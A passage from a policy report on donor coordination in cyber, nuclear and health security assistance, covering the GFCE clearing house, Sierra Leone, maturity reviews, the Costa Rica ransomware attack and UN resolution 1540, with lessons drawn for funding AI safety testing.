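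The Forum acted on some of this advice. Its members produced a catalogue of the support available for national cyber strategies, partly to speed up the clearing house, according to *Catalog of Project Options for the National Cybersecurity Strategy (NCS) Cycle* (GCSCC, a research centre at Oxford). Britain sponsored a coordinator for the clearing house, but only from September 2021 to March 2022 (GFCE's *Clearing House Coordinator/Global Partnerships Manager (UK FCDO)*). Seven months is a short time to win the trust of ministries and donors, and the Forum has since had to cover the job in other ways.

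### Sierra Leone asks twice

Sierra Leone first used the clearing house in 2019 to seek help with a national cyber security strategy. Cybil Portal's *Support to Sierra Leone National Cybersecurity Strategy Development* records a project that ran from October 2020 to March 2021. The country therefore waited at least nine months for the project to start, although some preparatory work had begun by May 2020. The government adopted a strategy for 2021 to 2025 and passed a cybercrime law in 2021.

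The Forum can claim only part of the credit for this apparent success. *Collaboration key to Sierra Leone's first national cyber security strategy*, an undated article on the British government's website, describes a first draft written with help from a Commonwealth programme. A consultant from Ghana had interviewed people for it, and the Sierra Leonean team had presented it to officials and companies. The project listed on Cybil also aimed to gather the views of people affected by the strategy. It may have built on the Commonwealth draft, or two sets of funders may have paid for much the same consultation. The Cybil entry doesn't mention the draft, so a donor checking the database would not have known about it.

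The government asked for help again in September 2022, to measure the country's cyber skills and then run training and public awareness campaigns. Pateguana and Noij report in *Sierra Leone to roll out cyber skills assessment* that the secretariat held a "Friends of Sierra Leone" meeting, which led to various offers, and that ITU then arranged 12 months of access to BitSight. This commercial service looks for weaknesses in an organisation's systems, and Sierra Leone could use it to monitor 20 organisations that run critical infrastructure.

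The service was probably useful, but to keep it after a year the government would have had to find another sponsor or pay for it itself. Despite the article's title, nobody had yet agreed to carry out the skills assessment. A company can extend a software licence to one more country at little cost, but a skills assessment takes weeks of somebody's time.

In November 2024, 26 months after the second request, the government advertised for a firm to write strategies for cyber skills and public awareness. The Government of Sierra Leone's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) places this work under the country's Digital Transformation Project, which the World Bank finances. The work overlapped with much of the assessment that Sierra Leone had requested. The World Bank, which was already paying for the country's digital systems, was a more likely source of money than the Forum's volunteers.

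Sierra Leone also opened a national incident response team and a forensics laboratory in January 2025, according to the West African regional bloc ECOWAS (2025). These are the most concrete gains in cyber capacity described here, but no published source links them to the clearing house.

### How many requests were met?

The Forum completed two clearing house cases in 2022. Its website also lists four countries it has helped: Tunisia and Sierra Leone with strategies, Senegal with an incident response team and a framework for protecting critical infrastructure, and The Gambia with cybercrime law. Neither figure shows how many countries asked for help and received none, which is what another government would most want to know before writing a request.

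The service's start date is uncertain. Pateguana, its coordinator, dates it to 2015, but the Forum's May 2020 report refers to one and a half years of experience, which implies a start around late 2018. The later date is more likely, since the Forum did not create a clearing house group until 2019.

At two cases a year, giving one project to each of the 92 vulnerable states on the UN's list would take 46 years. The Forum may have handled more cases in other years, and members who meet in its working groups can arrange projects without a formal request. But Cybil lists close to 950 projects, and donors evidently set up nearly all of them in other ways.

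Pateguana's conditions for success help to explain this. A country needs a clear political mandate, a strategic vision for securing cyberspace, and an institution that can run the project. These conditions are reasonable, since a project with no institution to run it will probably fail, but the countries in the most trouble do not meet all three. Pateguana also expects the country's vision to fit the Forum's mission of an "open, free, peaceful, and secure digital world". A government that censors its citizens may not qualify, even though its hospitals are as vulnerable to hackers as those in other countries.

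### Funds, principles and conferences

The clearing house has no large fund behind it, but the World Bank opened one for cyber security in 2021. Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands pay into this trust fund, which supports low- and middle-income countries, with an emphasis on building knowledge. The Bank also uses such grants to prepare countries for loans or to add security to digital projects it is already financing.

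Connecting grants to loans in this way makes much more help available. A grant might pay for a review of a country's defences, and a loan could then pay to repair them. The Inter-American Development Bank approved its first loan purely for cyber security in 2018, to Uruguay. However, loans suit a country like Uruguay better than one like Sierra Leone. Most loans also pay for systems and set-up costs, so the government still has to find money for salaries afterwards.

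UN member states agreed on principles for this assistance in 2021, through a cyber security working group open to all of them. Under the principles, capacity-building should respond to needs that the recipient country has identified, respect its sovereignty, and be "politically neutral, transparent, accountable, and without conditions". The principles also cover human rights and equal treatment of women. They are voluntary, and no UN body checks whether donors follow them.

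The UN held its first event wholly about cyber capacity-building on 10 May 2024, according to *Accelerating ICT Security Capacity-Building* (2024) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The working group finished in July 2025, when governments agreed to replace it with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, due to begin work by March 2026. One of its two thematic groups deals with capacity-building, so officials from poor countries will have a regular place to say what they need. The group would be more useful if donors had to report back a year later on what they had done about those needs.

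The Forum has meanwhile tried to interest development agencies in cyber security. It organised a conference in Accra in November 2023 with the World Bank, the World Economic Forum, the CyberPeace Institute and Ghana's government (GFCE). The conference produced the Accra Call, a set of voluntary actions meant to make cyber security part of ordinary development work. One action is to coordinate assistance under local leadership. This is a good idea, because a planning ministry that already tracks donors in health and farming could add cyber projects to its list.

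A second conference, held in Geneva in May 2025, aimed to encourage countries and organisations to carry out the Accra actions within their own mandates (GCSCC's *Global Conference on Cyber Capacity Building*). One session dealt with the growing need for better ways to measure the results of assistance, according to GCSCC. The Forum's members were still discussing this problem ten years after its founding. Organisers of AI assistance would do well to decide how they will measure results before their first conference.

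New organisations also continued to enter the field. In 2025, Saudi Arabia's cyber security authority and its partners launched a Global Initiative for Capacity Building in Cyberspace with several UN agencies, according to Zawya's *Securing infrastructure, enabling growth* (2025).

### Why donors still overlap

Barmpaliou and Pawlak blame two kinds of fragmentation. Operational fragmentation occurs because the field keeps expanding into topics such as disinformation and AI, while its limited money is scattered among many organisations. Each new topic brings in people with their own missions and budgets, who have little reason to give up a project just because someone else runs a similar one.

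Ideological fragmentation comes from disagreement between states about how the internet should work. Donors choose partners who share their views, and may avoid a country whose networks use equipment they consider risky. Donors also redirect money for security reasons. After Russia invaded Ukraine, many European donors moved significant resources to Ukraine, Moldova, Georgia and the Western Balkans. This was a sensible response to the war, but a country in West Africa could lose support through no fault of its own.

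The two kinds of fragmentation combine into four possible futures.

| | Donors coordinate poorly | Donors coordinate well |
|---|---|---|
| **States disagree strongly** | "Zone of confrontation": many rival offers, chosen for short-term gain | "Zone of prosperity": rivalry continues, but practitioners share information |
| **States mostly agree** | "Zone of stability": less politics, but duplicated projects and repeated needs assessments | "Zone of stability and prosperity": joint planning around what countries need |

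Barmpaliou and Pawlak currently place cyber assistance in the zone of confrontation. They consider a move to full agreement and good coordination highly improbable, so they recommend working on one problem at a time. States could reduce the political conflict through regular talks and confidence-building measures, or the people who run projects could become more professional and cooperate despite the conflict. Barmpaliou and Pawlak consider the second course the most realistic.

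Their proposals for this include standard reports on funding for cyber projects, regular meetings between the departments of each donor government, and needs assessments developed with the partner country. They also want donors to favour bids that include local organisations, because Western companies and charities lead most of the non-government work.

Standard funding reports would probably help most. They would show a ministry how much each donor spends in its country, without requiring donors to agree on anything else. Some of the other proposals would add to the crowding. The study suggests a new global panel and a central information platform, although the platform would build on Cybil and a UN portal. The study also expresses doubt that the UN should run cyber assistance from the top, so improving Cybil would be simpler than building something above it.

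The study is more convincing on why donors overlap than on how much they do. It does not estimate the number of duplicated projects or their cost, and its map relies largely on what the organisations report about themselves. The Institute commissioned it for an event that the Forum co-hosted, so its praise of the Forum's unique position may not be impartial. Its description of the problem is still credible, because it is unflattering to the donors who paid for the study.

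### Who decides what is missing?

Development scholars raise the more basic objection that donors define the "gaps" they then offer to fill. James Ferguson's *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990) gives a classic example from Lesotho. Development agencies described the country as a traditional farming economy in need of roads and agricultural advice, although many rural families lived on wages from South African mines. This description suited the agencies because they could supply roads and advice but do nothing about the mines.

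On this view, the "capacity gap" in cyber security is whatever donors know how to provide. The requests on the clearing house's website give this argument some support. Countries asked mainly for strategies, incident response teams and cybercrime laws, which are also the three traditional products of cyber assistance, according to Barmpaliou and Pawlak. Perhaps those were the countries' greatest needs, but officials may also have learned to ask for what donors offer, which they can see in a catalogue of available projects.

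Donors also benefit from what they provide. Foreign police can obtain evidence more easily from a country with a compatible cybercrime law. Companies that pay for training gain future employees and a chance to influence regulation. A recipient government might care more about cheap internet access or foreign spying, but few donors would offer to help it investigate their own intelligence services.

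Barmpaliou and Pawlak accept much of this criticism. They write that funding decisions often aim to persuade countries to adopt a donor's view of cyberspace and neglect the needs those countries identify. They avoid the word "recipients" because it suggests that governments have no active role. They propose keeping the assistance but changing who makes the decisions, through local organisations, regional bodies and exchanges between poorer countries.

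Practitioners can also point to what governments do for themselves. Mariama Yormah, Sierra Leone's cyber security coordinator, said the second request came from the action plan in the country's own strategy. Foreign funders had helped write that strategy, so this evidence is not conclusive, but the government also passed a law and chose to return to the clearing house.

The objection is therefore stronger as a warning about which needs get funded than as a claim that the needs are invented. If criminals lock a hospital's computers, patients suffer whether or not a donor had identified the lack of a response team as a gap. The critics are right to ask why Sierra Leone quickly got a company's monitoring service while its skills assessment had to wait. Any clearing house could test the objection by publishing the requests it could not meet. If most were for things donors don't usually sell,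 the critics would have a strong case.

### Funding cuts

The Forum depends on a few governments, and one of the largest is leaving. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the Forum. The State Department had paid for the web version of the Forum's project catalogue. USAID, which financed cyber projects directly and ran a scheme to attract private investors, had already closed in 2025.

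Private funding has shrunk too. The Hewlett Foundation, one of very few large foundations to prioritise cyber security, ended its ten-year programme in 2023.

It is unclear how many projects these decisions ended, because donors do not report their cyber spending in a common format. If they did, a ministry that lost its American adviser could at least have seen which other donors were nearby and had money left. The cuts also show that the Forum's own funding is vulnerable. Members value its database and secretariat, but a donor looking for savings can stop funding them without closing a project in any particular country.

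### What AI assistance can copy

AI donors should copy the database first. They have dozens of projects now, as cyber donors did around 2015, and a complete list will be much harder to compile once there are hundreds. Each entry should include the amount of funding, the end date and what officials could do afterwards that they could not do before.

A clearing house for AI safety is also worth having, with three changes. It should answer every request within a fixed time, such as 30 days, even if the answer is no. It should help ministries write their requests, since a donor can price "four testers and a lawyer for four years". It should also have some money of its own for requests that no donor takes up. At the $50,000 a year per tester assumed earlier, $1 million would pay for two testers in each of ten countries for a year. Each country would then have people in place while it looked for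 a longer-term funder.

It should leave out any test of a country's political values, because Chinese and American companies sell AI to governments of every kind, and a dangerous chatbot harms patients under all of them. But the requirement for a clear mandate is worth keeping.

The main obstacle to applying this model to AI safety is a shortage of experts. Incident response to cyber attacks is an established profession, with almost 600 teams in its main international association, many of which train newcomers. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation also gives national teams free information about threats. Few people have experience of testing advanced AI models, and most of them work for AI companies or a handful of safety institutes. A clearing house for AI could therefore have no one to send, even when a request is excellent. Its organisers would have to train graders and testers as well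 as match them with requests, perhaps beginning with the guidelines that Kenya, Singapore and their partners wrote for testing in ten languages.

Donations from companies are also more awkward in AI than in cyber security. A cyber security firm that donates a monitoring service helps a country watch for criminals, whereas an AI company would be helping a regulator examine the company's own product. The clearing house could accept model access from companies but should find someone else to train the testers.

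The Forum has begun to discuss AI, mostly as part of cyber security. It held an event on AI with a partner organisation, CPED, in April 2024 (GFCE), and GFCE's *Annual Meeting 2024 Report* (2024) lists a session on what emerging technologies mean for capacity-building. The cybercrime group has held a session on AI regulation, and the Geneva conference included one on AI and cyber security. These meetings are for exchanging ideas and do not yet provide a service that a ministry could ask to test a chatbot.

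The Forum would be well suited to the part of AI safety that deals with break-ins by AI agents. When an agent breaks into a government portal, as in the Medicare case, the national cyber team will respond first. The Forum's incident response group could add AI agents to its exercises and guides, and collect contact details for the people at each AI company who can say what an agent did. Requests for help testing medical chatbots in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language, should go to the AI safety institutes and the funders of African language data, because that work requires different people. These organizations could use the Forum's four steps without joining it.

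## Cyber assistance: maturity reviews and the attack on Costa Rica

Cyber donors can look up almost a thousand projects in a public database, but they know very little about whether these projects make anyone safer. The best data come from Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), which has worked with partners to review and rate about 96 countries. Countries with higher ratings have less pirated software and use digital technology more, but researchers have not shown that they suffer fewer attacks or that foreign help raised their ratings. Costa Rica had a strategy and a response team, and had been reviewed twice, when criminals shut down its tax and health systems in 2022.

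### How a country gets its rating

GCSCC's *Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations (CMM)* (2021) is a maturity model, a scale of defined stages for rating a country's capacity. It has five dimensions:

- policy and strategy, including incident response and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- culture and society, such as whether people trust online services and can report a crime;
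- knowledge and capabilities, meaning education, training and research;
- law and regulation, including whether police and courts can enforce the rules;
- standards and technologies, such as security controls and software quality.

The dimensions contain 23 factors and almost 800 indicators, according to GCSCC. Most indicators are yes-or-no questions, and a country must meet every indicator in a stage to reach that stage. The last column of this table is an invented example.

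| Stage | Meaning | Example: a response team |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Nothing exists, or only early discussions | Officials talk about creating a team |
| Formative | Some activity, perhaps disorganised | Two officials answer the phone when hackers attack a ministry |
| Established | The parts are in place and evidence shows that they work | The team has staff, a public contact and a record of cases |
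| Strategic | The country has chosen which parts matter most to it | The team covers hospitals first and can explain why |
| Dynamic | The country adapts quickly to new threats and leads internationally | The team moves staff within days and helps its neighbours |

A standard review has four steps.

1. The government invites the reviewers. OCSC, the Oceania Cyber Security Centre in Australia, describes its own reviews as by invitation only.
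2. Two to four researchers visit for three or four days. They hold about ten group discussions of two hours each with officials, police, companies and universities, and cover every dimension in at least two groups.
3. The researchers check the answers against documents and write a report with recommendations. This takes about six weeks, according to GFCE's *Assess national cybersecurity capacity using a maturity model*, and a board of experts then reviews the draft.
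4. The government comments on the ratings, agrees them with the researchers and publishes the report.

The fourth step often added as much as a year to a review. It corrects mistakes and makes the government more likely to use the report, but it also lets the government argue for a better rating. This is tolerable while the rating is only advice, but governments would have a strong reason to argue harder if a donor paid them for higher ratings.

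A maturity review bases its recommendations on the indicators a country has missed. For example, a country reaches the established stage for awareness campaigns only if its national campaign has explicit links to its cyber security strategy. If those links are missing, reviewers can recommend adding them. This advice is clear and easy to follow, but a ministry could carry it out by editing a document, without making any computers more secure.

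### Few countries have a second rating

By June 2025 there had been more than 140 reviews, according to GCSCC's *CMM Reviews Around the World*. Forty countries on its list have had more than one, but 32 of these are in Latin America and the Caribbean, which the Organization of American States (OAS) and the Inter-American Development Bank covered in 2016 and 2020. The other eight are Cyprus, Fiji, Kosovo, Lesotho, Malawi, Montenegro, Rwanda and Uganda.

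The cyber clearing house lists four countries as helped, including Sierra Leone, and none of them has had a second review. Sierra Leone's only review dates from 2016, five years before it adopted its strategy and nine years before it opened a response team. A second review would need only a few days of fieldwork and could show whether the country's rating has risen.

The Latin American ratings are less reliable for measuring progress. In the first round, OAS sent out questionnaires instead of visiting, combined the answers and asked each government to validate the result. GCSCC also revised the model in 2021, so ratings from before and after that year are based on slightly different versions.

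OCSC offers to repeat a review to check whether the projects carried out in between improved a country's capacity. This is sensible, but Fiji is the only Pacific island state on the list with two reviews to compare.

Even a clear rise in ratings would not prove that a donor caused it. Suppose ten countries receive help and their average rating goes from 1.4 to 1.7, while ten similar countries without help go from 1.4 to 1.6. The donor can claim a gain of 0.1 at most, because the helped countries would probably have gained the other 0.2 anyway. Donors rarely collect ratings for similar countries that they did not help.

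### Do higher ratings mean fewer attacks?

Creese, Dutton and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Capacity Building*, averaged each country's ratings to give it a score from 1 to 5. They covered 73 countries, of which GCSCC or its partners had visited 42 and OAS had surveyed the other 31. The mean score was 1.67, and 58 countries scored below 2.

The researchers then compared the scores with six outcomes, adjusting for income per person, the number of internet users and the share of the population online. A score one stage higher, about twice the standard deviation of the scores, was associated with the following differences.

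| Outcome | Countries | Difference for one additional stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed software, as a share of all software on personal computers | 40 | 18 percentage points lower |
| Share of Microsoft-protected computers that encountered malware | 41 | 5 percentage points lower, not statistically significant |
| Individuals' use of digital technology (scale of 1 to 7) | 58 | 0.61 higher |
| Businesses' use (same scale) | 58 | 0.60 higher |
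| Government's use (same scale) | 58 | 0.69 higher |
| Citizens' voice and government accountability (scale of about −2.5 to 2.5) | 73 | 0.56 higher |

Malware is the only outcome in the table that measures attacks, and it gave the weakest result. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15 points lower to 4 points higher, so the true effect could be a large benefit or nothing. Creese and colleagues attribute this to missing data and stress that the estimate has the expected sign. That explanation is reasonable with only 41 countries, but the study is still not good evidence that a higher rating protects people from malware.

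The other outcomes are further from security. Less piracy should help indirectly, because people with pirated software may miss security updates. The maturity model also gives countries credit for laws on freedom of expression, so a link between the score and citizens' voice is less surprising. The data on digital use end in 2016, but the reviews continued until 2020, so for countries reviewed after 2016, the researchers measured the supposed effect before the supposed cause.

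Wealth is a bigger problem, because income per person alone explains 44 per cent of the variation in scores. A rich country can pay for security staff, licensed software and online public services, so these would tend to occur together even if the security staff achieved nothing. Adjusting for income only partly solves this, because some poor countries have well-run ministries, which could produce both a good rating and good online services. Causation may also run the other way, since a government has more reason to invest in security once millions of people bank online.

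In their preprint, the researchers also greatly overstate the effect of income. They write that a one per cent increase in income would raise a country's score by 0.22, but their equation uses the logarithm of income, so the correct figure is about 0.002. Even doubling a country's income would add only about 0.15.

More importantly for donors, none of the equations includes foreign assistance, so the study can show whether countries with more capacity do better, but not whether aid gave them that capacity. A country could have earned a high score entirely with its own money.

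Later studies by overlapping teams do not settle that question. *The social and cultural shaping of cybersecurity capacity building* (Creese, Dutton and Esteve-González, 2021) found that development and the scale of internet use explained most regional differences in 78 countries. *Cybersecurity education, awareness raising, and training initiatives* (Shillair, Esteve-González and colleagues, 2022) compared training and awareness work in 80 countries with the vitality of internet use, which again is not a measure of attacks.

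In the 78-country study, Creese and colleagues identified some countries whose capacity was higher or lower than their development and internet use would predict. Researchers could next compare the help these two groups received, including who provided it and for how long.

### Evaluations of actual programmes

Independent evaluations that compare incidents, losses or recovery times before and after a particular cyber project should give a better answer, but it is hard to find even one. The British foreign ministry commissioned an independent study of the maturity reviews. According to GCSCC's summary, the study found that the reviews increased awareness and cooperation within governments, clarified responsibilities and provided evidence for larger budgets. These results are useful, but the summary contains no numbers and no information on whether countries became harder to attack.

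Donors' accounts are more enthusiastic. The UK government's *Cyber and tech security programme case study* claims that British capacity-building "delivers proven development impact" and lists British influence among the benefits. Donors have budgets to defend, so their assessments of their own programmes are unreliable.

GCSCC's *A Decade of Research on Cybersecurity Capacity* reports that Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who heads a digital policy institute in Berlin, told its 2024 conference that there was little hard data on the impact of capacity-building. GCSCC, Royal Holloway and the organisation Integrity have started a project to improve evaluations. According to GCSCC's *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation*, practitioners disagree on what counts as a cyber intervention, whom it should help, what results to expect and which data to use.

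The project plans to publish models of how each kind of assistance should work, advice on data and methods, and examples, but it probably cannot deliver all of this without more money or help. Sheriff (2025), in *A Tale of Two Conferences*, calls the early state of evaluation surprising but "oddly encouraging" because researchers and practitioners still have room to adapt, though it is less encouraging for a finance minister deciding whether to keep paying for a response team.

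### Costa Rica had the standard products

Costa Rica is a useful test case because, before the attack, it had already done much of what cyber donors recommend. The government created a national incident response team in 2012 and adopted a strategy in 2017 with help from the Organization of American States. It also had maturity reviews in 2016 and 2020, when most countries had not yet had two.

The attacks used ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The first wave began on 17 April 2022 and the second on 31 May, according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* by CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. The suspects are two criminal groups, Conti and Hive, both reportedly based in Russia. The attacks targeted 27 public institutions, including the finance ministry and the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. They also targeted the science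 and technology ministry, which houses the national response team.

The state could not pay some of its employees, trade stopped, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, according to AS/COA's *LatAm in Focus*. The second wave damaged about 85 per cent of the social security fund's servers. It infected 120 of 315 computers and other devices in a hospital near the Panamanian border.

Conti asked for $10 million, and the government refused to pay. AS/COA puts the cost of the attack at roughly $30 million a day. Over two months this would come to $1.8 billion, or between 2 and 3 per cent of the country's annual output, which seems too high. The daily figure probably fits only the worst days, when exporters could not clear customs. The attack also affected public finances less than one might expect. *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks* reports that the government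 temporarily could not collect taxes digitally, but still forecasts a deficit close to the expected 4.8 per cent of output.

A firmer number is the $25 million the government spent trying to recover data, according to QCostarica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data*. It recovered only some of the data, and some patients' clinical records are permanently lost.

### What failed

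The social security fund permanently lost records, which suggests that it had no complete, usable backup out of the attackers' reach. A national strategy can recommend such backups, but someone in each institution has to make them and regularly check that they work.

The fund also had 44 days between the first wave and the second, when the whole country knew that criminals were attacking public institutions. A response team with enough people could have used those six weeks to visit the largest institutions that were still working, disconnect their backups from the network and close unused accounts. It might not have finished in time, but the hospitals were an obvious place to start.

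President Rodrigo Chaves blamed "decades of negligence", as quoted in The Record's *President describes a Costa Rica armed for cyberdefense*. He took office between the two waves, so he could easily blame his predecessors. But national auditors found similar weaknesses during his presidency. In May 2023, more than a year after the first wave, the Contraloría General de la República's *Informe de auditoría de carácter especial sobre la seguridad de la información* (2023), a draft audit of the health ministry, reported that the ministry still lacked cybersecurity risk management.

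### The help that came afterwards

The United States provided rapid support after the attacks, and Spain, Israel and Microsoft also gave technical help. The large sums came later. In March 2023, 11 months after the first wave, the United States announced $25 million for a national centre to detect and respond to attacks and for protecting government systems, according to The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on U.S. Cybersecurity Support* (2023). *The Role of International Assistance in Cyber Incident Response* (Lostri and Wood, 2023) points out that the money still needed approval from Congress.

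In August the American military announced another $9.8 million over three years to set up a second centre inside the public security ministry by 2026 (U.S. Southern Command's *Partnership with Costa Rica to Establish Cyber Security* (2023)). The two centres may have different jobs, but they will compete for the same few analysts in a country of about five million people. Britain supported a third maturity review in 2024.

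The American pledges totalled $34.8 million, in a field where projects above $10 million are rare. Axios' *U.S. grants Costa Rica $25M to bolster cybersecurity efforts* (2023) reports that Albania received $50 million after an attack linked to the Iranian state, and describes a growing practice of helping allied nations after such attacks. Ministers in other countries could conclude that donors give large sums for cyber security only after a major attack, and mainly to their allies.

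### Would different help have mattered?

Costa Rica could have reduced the damage with offline backups, stronger login checks and regular practice in restoring data. Better preparation might not have kept the attackers out, since a year earlier Conti had crippled the health service of Ireland, a much richer country.

A rough calculation suggests that this would have been a good investment. Suppose a comparable attack costs $325 million, with $25 million for data recovery and $30 million for each of ten days of disruption. A $5 million-a-year programme of backups and inspections would pay for itself if it reduced the yearly chance of such an attack by about 1.5 percentage points. If it halved the damage but didn't make attacks less likely, it would break even when the yearly chance of an attack was about 3 per cent. These assumptions are crude, but they leave a wide margin for error in a country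 where two groups succeeded within seven weeks.

Money alone would not have been enough, because response teams often depend on other institutions to follow their advice, and a hospital director with a tight budget may prefer to buy a scanner. *Developing Digital Capacity*, a conference paper on cyber strategies in more than 100 states, argues that assistance tends to give technical agencies more autonomy. Autonomy may help a team hire good people, but it does not give the team the power to order a hospital to keep backups. A donor could have asked for that power to be written into law before paying for equipment.

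The case shows that a country can have a strategy and reviews and still be unable to restore its patients' records. A reviewer could have tested this ability in 2020 by asking the social security fund to restore one clinic's files from an offline copy while the reviewer watched. The strategy and reviews may still have been useful, since the damage might have been worse without them.

### What AI donors should count

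Evaluators distinguish outputs, which a project produces, from outcomes, which are changes in what people can do. Donors tend to publish outputs because they are easy to count and almost always go up. Donors to AI safety projects could count some outcomes almost as easily.

| Measure | What it shows | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that led to a recorded decision | Officials use the results | Testers may choose easy systems |
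| Days from an incident report to a fix | The team can respond | The team may leave difficult reports open |
| Trained staff still in the job after two years | The capacity has lasted | Staff may stay without running any tests |
| People trained | People attended a course | The number rises even if everyone leaves |
| Strategies published | A document exists | The government may never pay for the measures |

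Staff retention is probably the easiest of these to measure, because a donor can ask the ministry for the names of its testers and check two years later how many are still there. If a fifth of the testers leave each year, a team of five will have about three of its original members after two years. If only one remains, the donor should ask about salaries before offering another course.

A rise in the number of incidents handled may only mean better reporting, as with Kenya's planned complaints channel. The team should therefore also record who discovered each incident and how long the harm had continued. A team shows much more skill when it finds an incident in its own logs within a day than when a foreign company reports one to it after four months.

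Small countries may have too few serious incidents to judge a team by. A donor could instead run an exercise, with the minister's permission but without warning the staff. For example, an evaluator could send the team a mock notice that an AI agent had opened files on the health ministry's portal, as in the Medicare case. The evaluator would then measure how long the team took to find the right logs and reach someone who could take the portal offline. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether the team had improved.

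A maturity model for AI safety would help with planning if it rewarded demonstrated ability and did not become another general readiness assessment like those Kenya went through. To reach the established stage, a country might have to show a test from the past 12 months and the decision that followed. The model should also use outside reviewers, because a government that negotiates its own rating is not impartial about its progress.

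Donors need a comparison group to find out whether the assistance caused an improvement. If 20 ministries apply for testing teams and there is money for ten, the fund could choose ten by lottery and promise the others places in the next round. It would collect the same information from all 20 before the first grants and again two years later. The fund would still support as many ministries as it could afford, although those with urgent problems might object to leaving the order to chance.

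Twenty ministries is a small sample, but it would be enough to detect a large effect. If eight of the ten funded ministries had tested a chatbot and acted on the result, compared with one of the ten still waiting, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such lotteries. If the numbers were five and three, chance could easily explain the difference, and the fund would have to combine several rounds before it could claim any success.

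## Nuclear, chemical and biological security assistance

Governments have agreed on what a country must be able to do about weapons materials and epidemics, but never about AI. The UN Security Council requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps governments plan how to protect radioactive material, using guidance approved by its members. The World Health Organization organises reviews of whether countries can detect and contain outbreaks as binding international rules require. The Security Council's system imposes the strongest obligation, but its efforts to match countries with donors have achieved little, while 93 states have adopted the IAEA's voluntary plans.

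### What resolution 1540 requires

The Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on all member states. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, states must not help private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against anyone who tries. They must also track and guard related materials, police their borders and control exports. These duties apply even to countries without weapons programmes, because smugglers can ship chemicals through any port.

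A committee of the Council's 15 members oversees the resolution with the help of up to nine experts. The committee does not impose sanctions or investigate violations. For each country, it fills in a table of obligations, marking an X where it considers the state has taken the required steps or cited a relevant law. An X does not mean that the state has fully met the obligation, so a country could have many X's even if its customs officers had no radiation detectors.

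The resolution also asks states to report on their progress, but the Arms Control Association points out that these requests are not binding. By 2011, 24 states had not sent a first report. By January 2023 that number had fallen to eight, but about a third of the states that had reported had never added to their first report.

### Why requests go unanswered

A government can request help by sending a standard form to the committee's chair or by including the request in its report. The committee passes the request to governments and organisations that offer assistance, and posts a summary online. A provider then has to volunteer to help, as in the cyber clearing house.

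The resolution gives donors and the countries requesting help a common vocabulary. An overview by UNICRI (2024), a UN crime research institute, sorts requests and offers under the same obligations, such as physical protection, border controls and export controls. A country that needs help with border controls can therefore find donors who work on them. By contrast, a request for help with "AI safety" could concern medical chatbots, deepfakes or break-ins by AI agents, which require different providers.

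In 2024 the Security Council heard that the committee had taken up 33 requests from 24 states. That is about one UN member in eight, although the Arms Control Association reported that most states still had obligations on which they had taken no action. The figure does not measure how many requests led to a project. Cupitt and Vecellio (2019), in *Match or Mismatch*, compared formal requests for help with border and export controls against a database of actual projects, and concluded that the main collections of information do not give a complete picture of the assistance. After two decades, a government considering a request still cannot look up how likely it is to receive help.

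Vague offers were an early problem. UN News' *Three dozen UN Member States offer to help others prevent weapons proliferation* describes the first 36 governments to volunteer. Many sent terse replies that asked for specific requests, gave an office address and limited help to their own region. But a state that has never written an export control law may not know which part to ask for help with. The committee has since encouraged more precise requests and can help states draft them as far as its resources and voluntary contributions allow.

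Competing national priorities are a deeper problem. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 Implementation* (Gahlaut 2019) reports that most countries understand their obligations after 14 years of outreach. Whether they act depends on whether they are willing to put this spending ahead of other needs and can get advice on "how" and "in what order" to proceed. Because the Security Council chose the goal, countries feel little ownership of it from the start. The United Nations suggests building the work into development projects, such as improvements to customs or public health, which gives finance ministers a better reason to support it.

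The committee has also overlooked some willing providers. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018), a network of research institutes, complained that the committee acknowledged offers from states and intergovernmental bodies but gave civil society no official role. Yet VERTIC, a British non-profit, had helped Malawi develop legislation on biological weapons in 2013. Drafting a law costs little compared with equipping a border, so by leaving out such groups the committee misses some of the cheapest help available.

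The Consortium wanted each state to write an action plan, base its request on it and then get active help finding a provider. Asada (2021) also called for a better matching system. By 2024, 48 states had submitted plans or priorities, but on the resolution's twentieth anniversary the Stimson Center, an American think tank, saw little hope of even modest changes to the assistance mechanism because of tensions between states. The center uses Canadian funding to maintain its own database of assistance, which is useful, but it is strange to leave this job to a think tank when a Security Council committee already exists.

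### How a state draws up a nuclear security plan

The IAEA starts with a plan and then seeks assistance. Its Integrated Nuclear Security Support Plans, the first of which dates from 2006, are also meant for states without nuclear reactors. Hospitals in these states may still use radioactive sources to treat cancer, for example, and a thief could spread the material with an ordinary explosive. The IAEA has since replaced "Support" in the name with "Sustainability", but the process is much the same.

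1. The state assesses its own needs. Since June 2025 it has been able to do this through an online questionnaire on a secure IAEA system.
2. Officials meet the IAEA's specialists. On average, 15 to 20 people attend from different institutions, such as the nuclear regulator, the police, customs and the health ministry.
3. Together they list the needs in six areas: policy, law, prevention, detection, response, and checking that the whole system keeps working. They also use the findings of earlier IAEA missions.
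4. The plan ranks the needs, names the institution responsible for each and sets deadlines.
5. The state accepts the plan and normally reviews it with the IAEA every three to four years.

The plan is voluntary and not legally binding, although the IAEA's brochure *The INSSP* describes acceptance as a commitment to pursue the agreed improvements. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Nuclear Security Sustainability Plan (INSSP)*, the plan includes all needs, regardless of who will meet them. This partly answers the objection that donors define "gaps" to match what they can supply, because a need that a state lists stays in the plan even if no donor wants to fund it.

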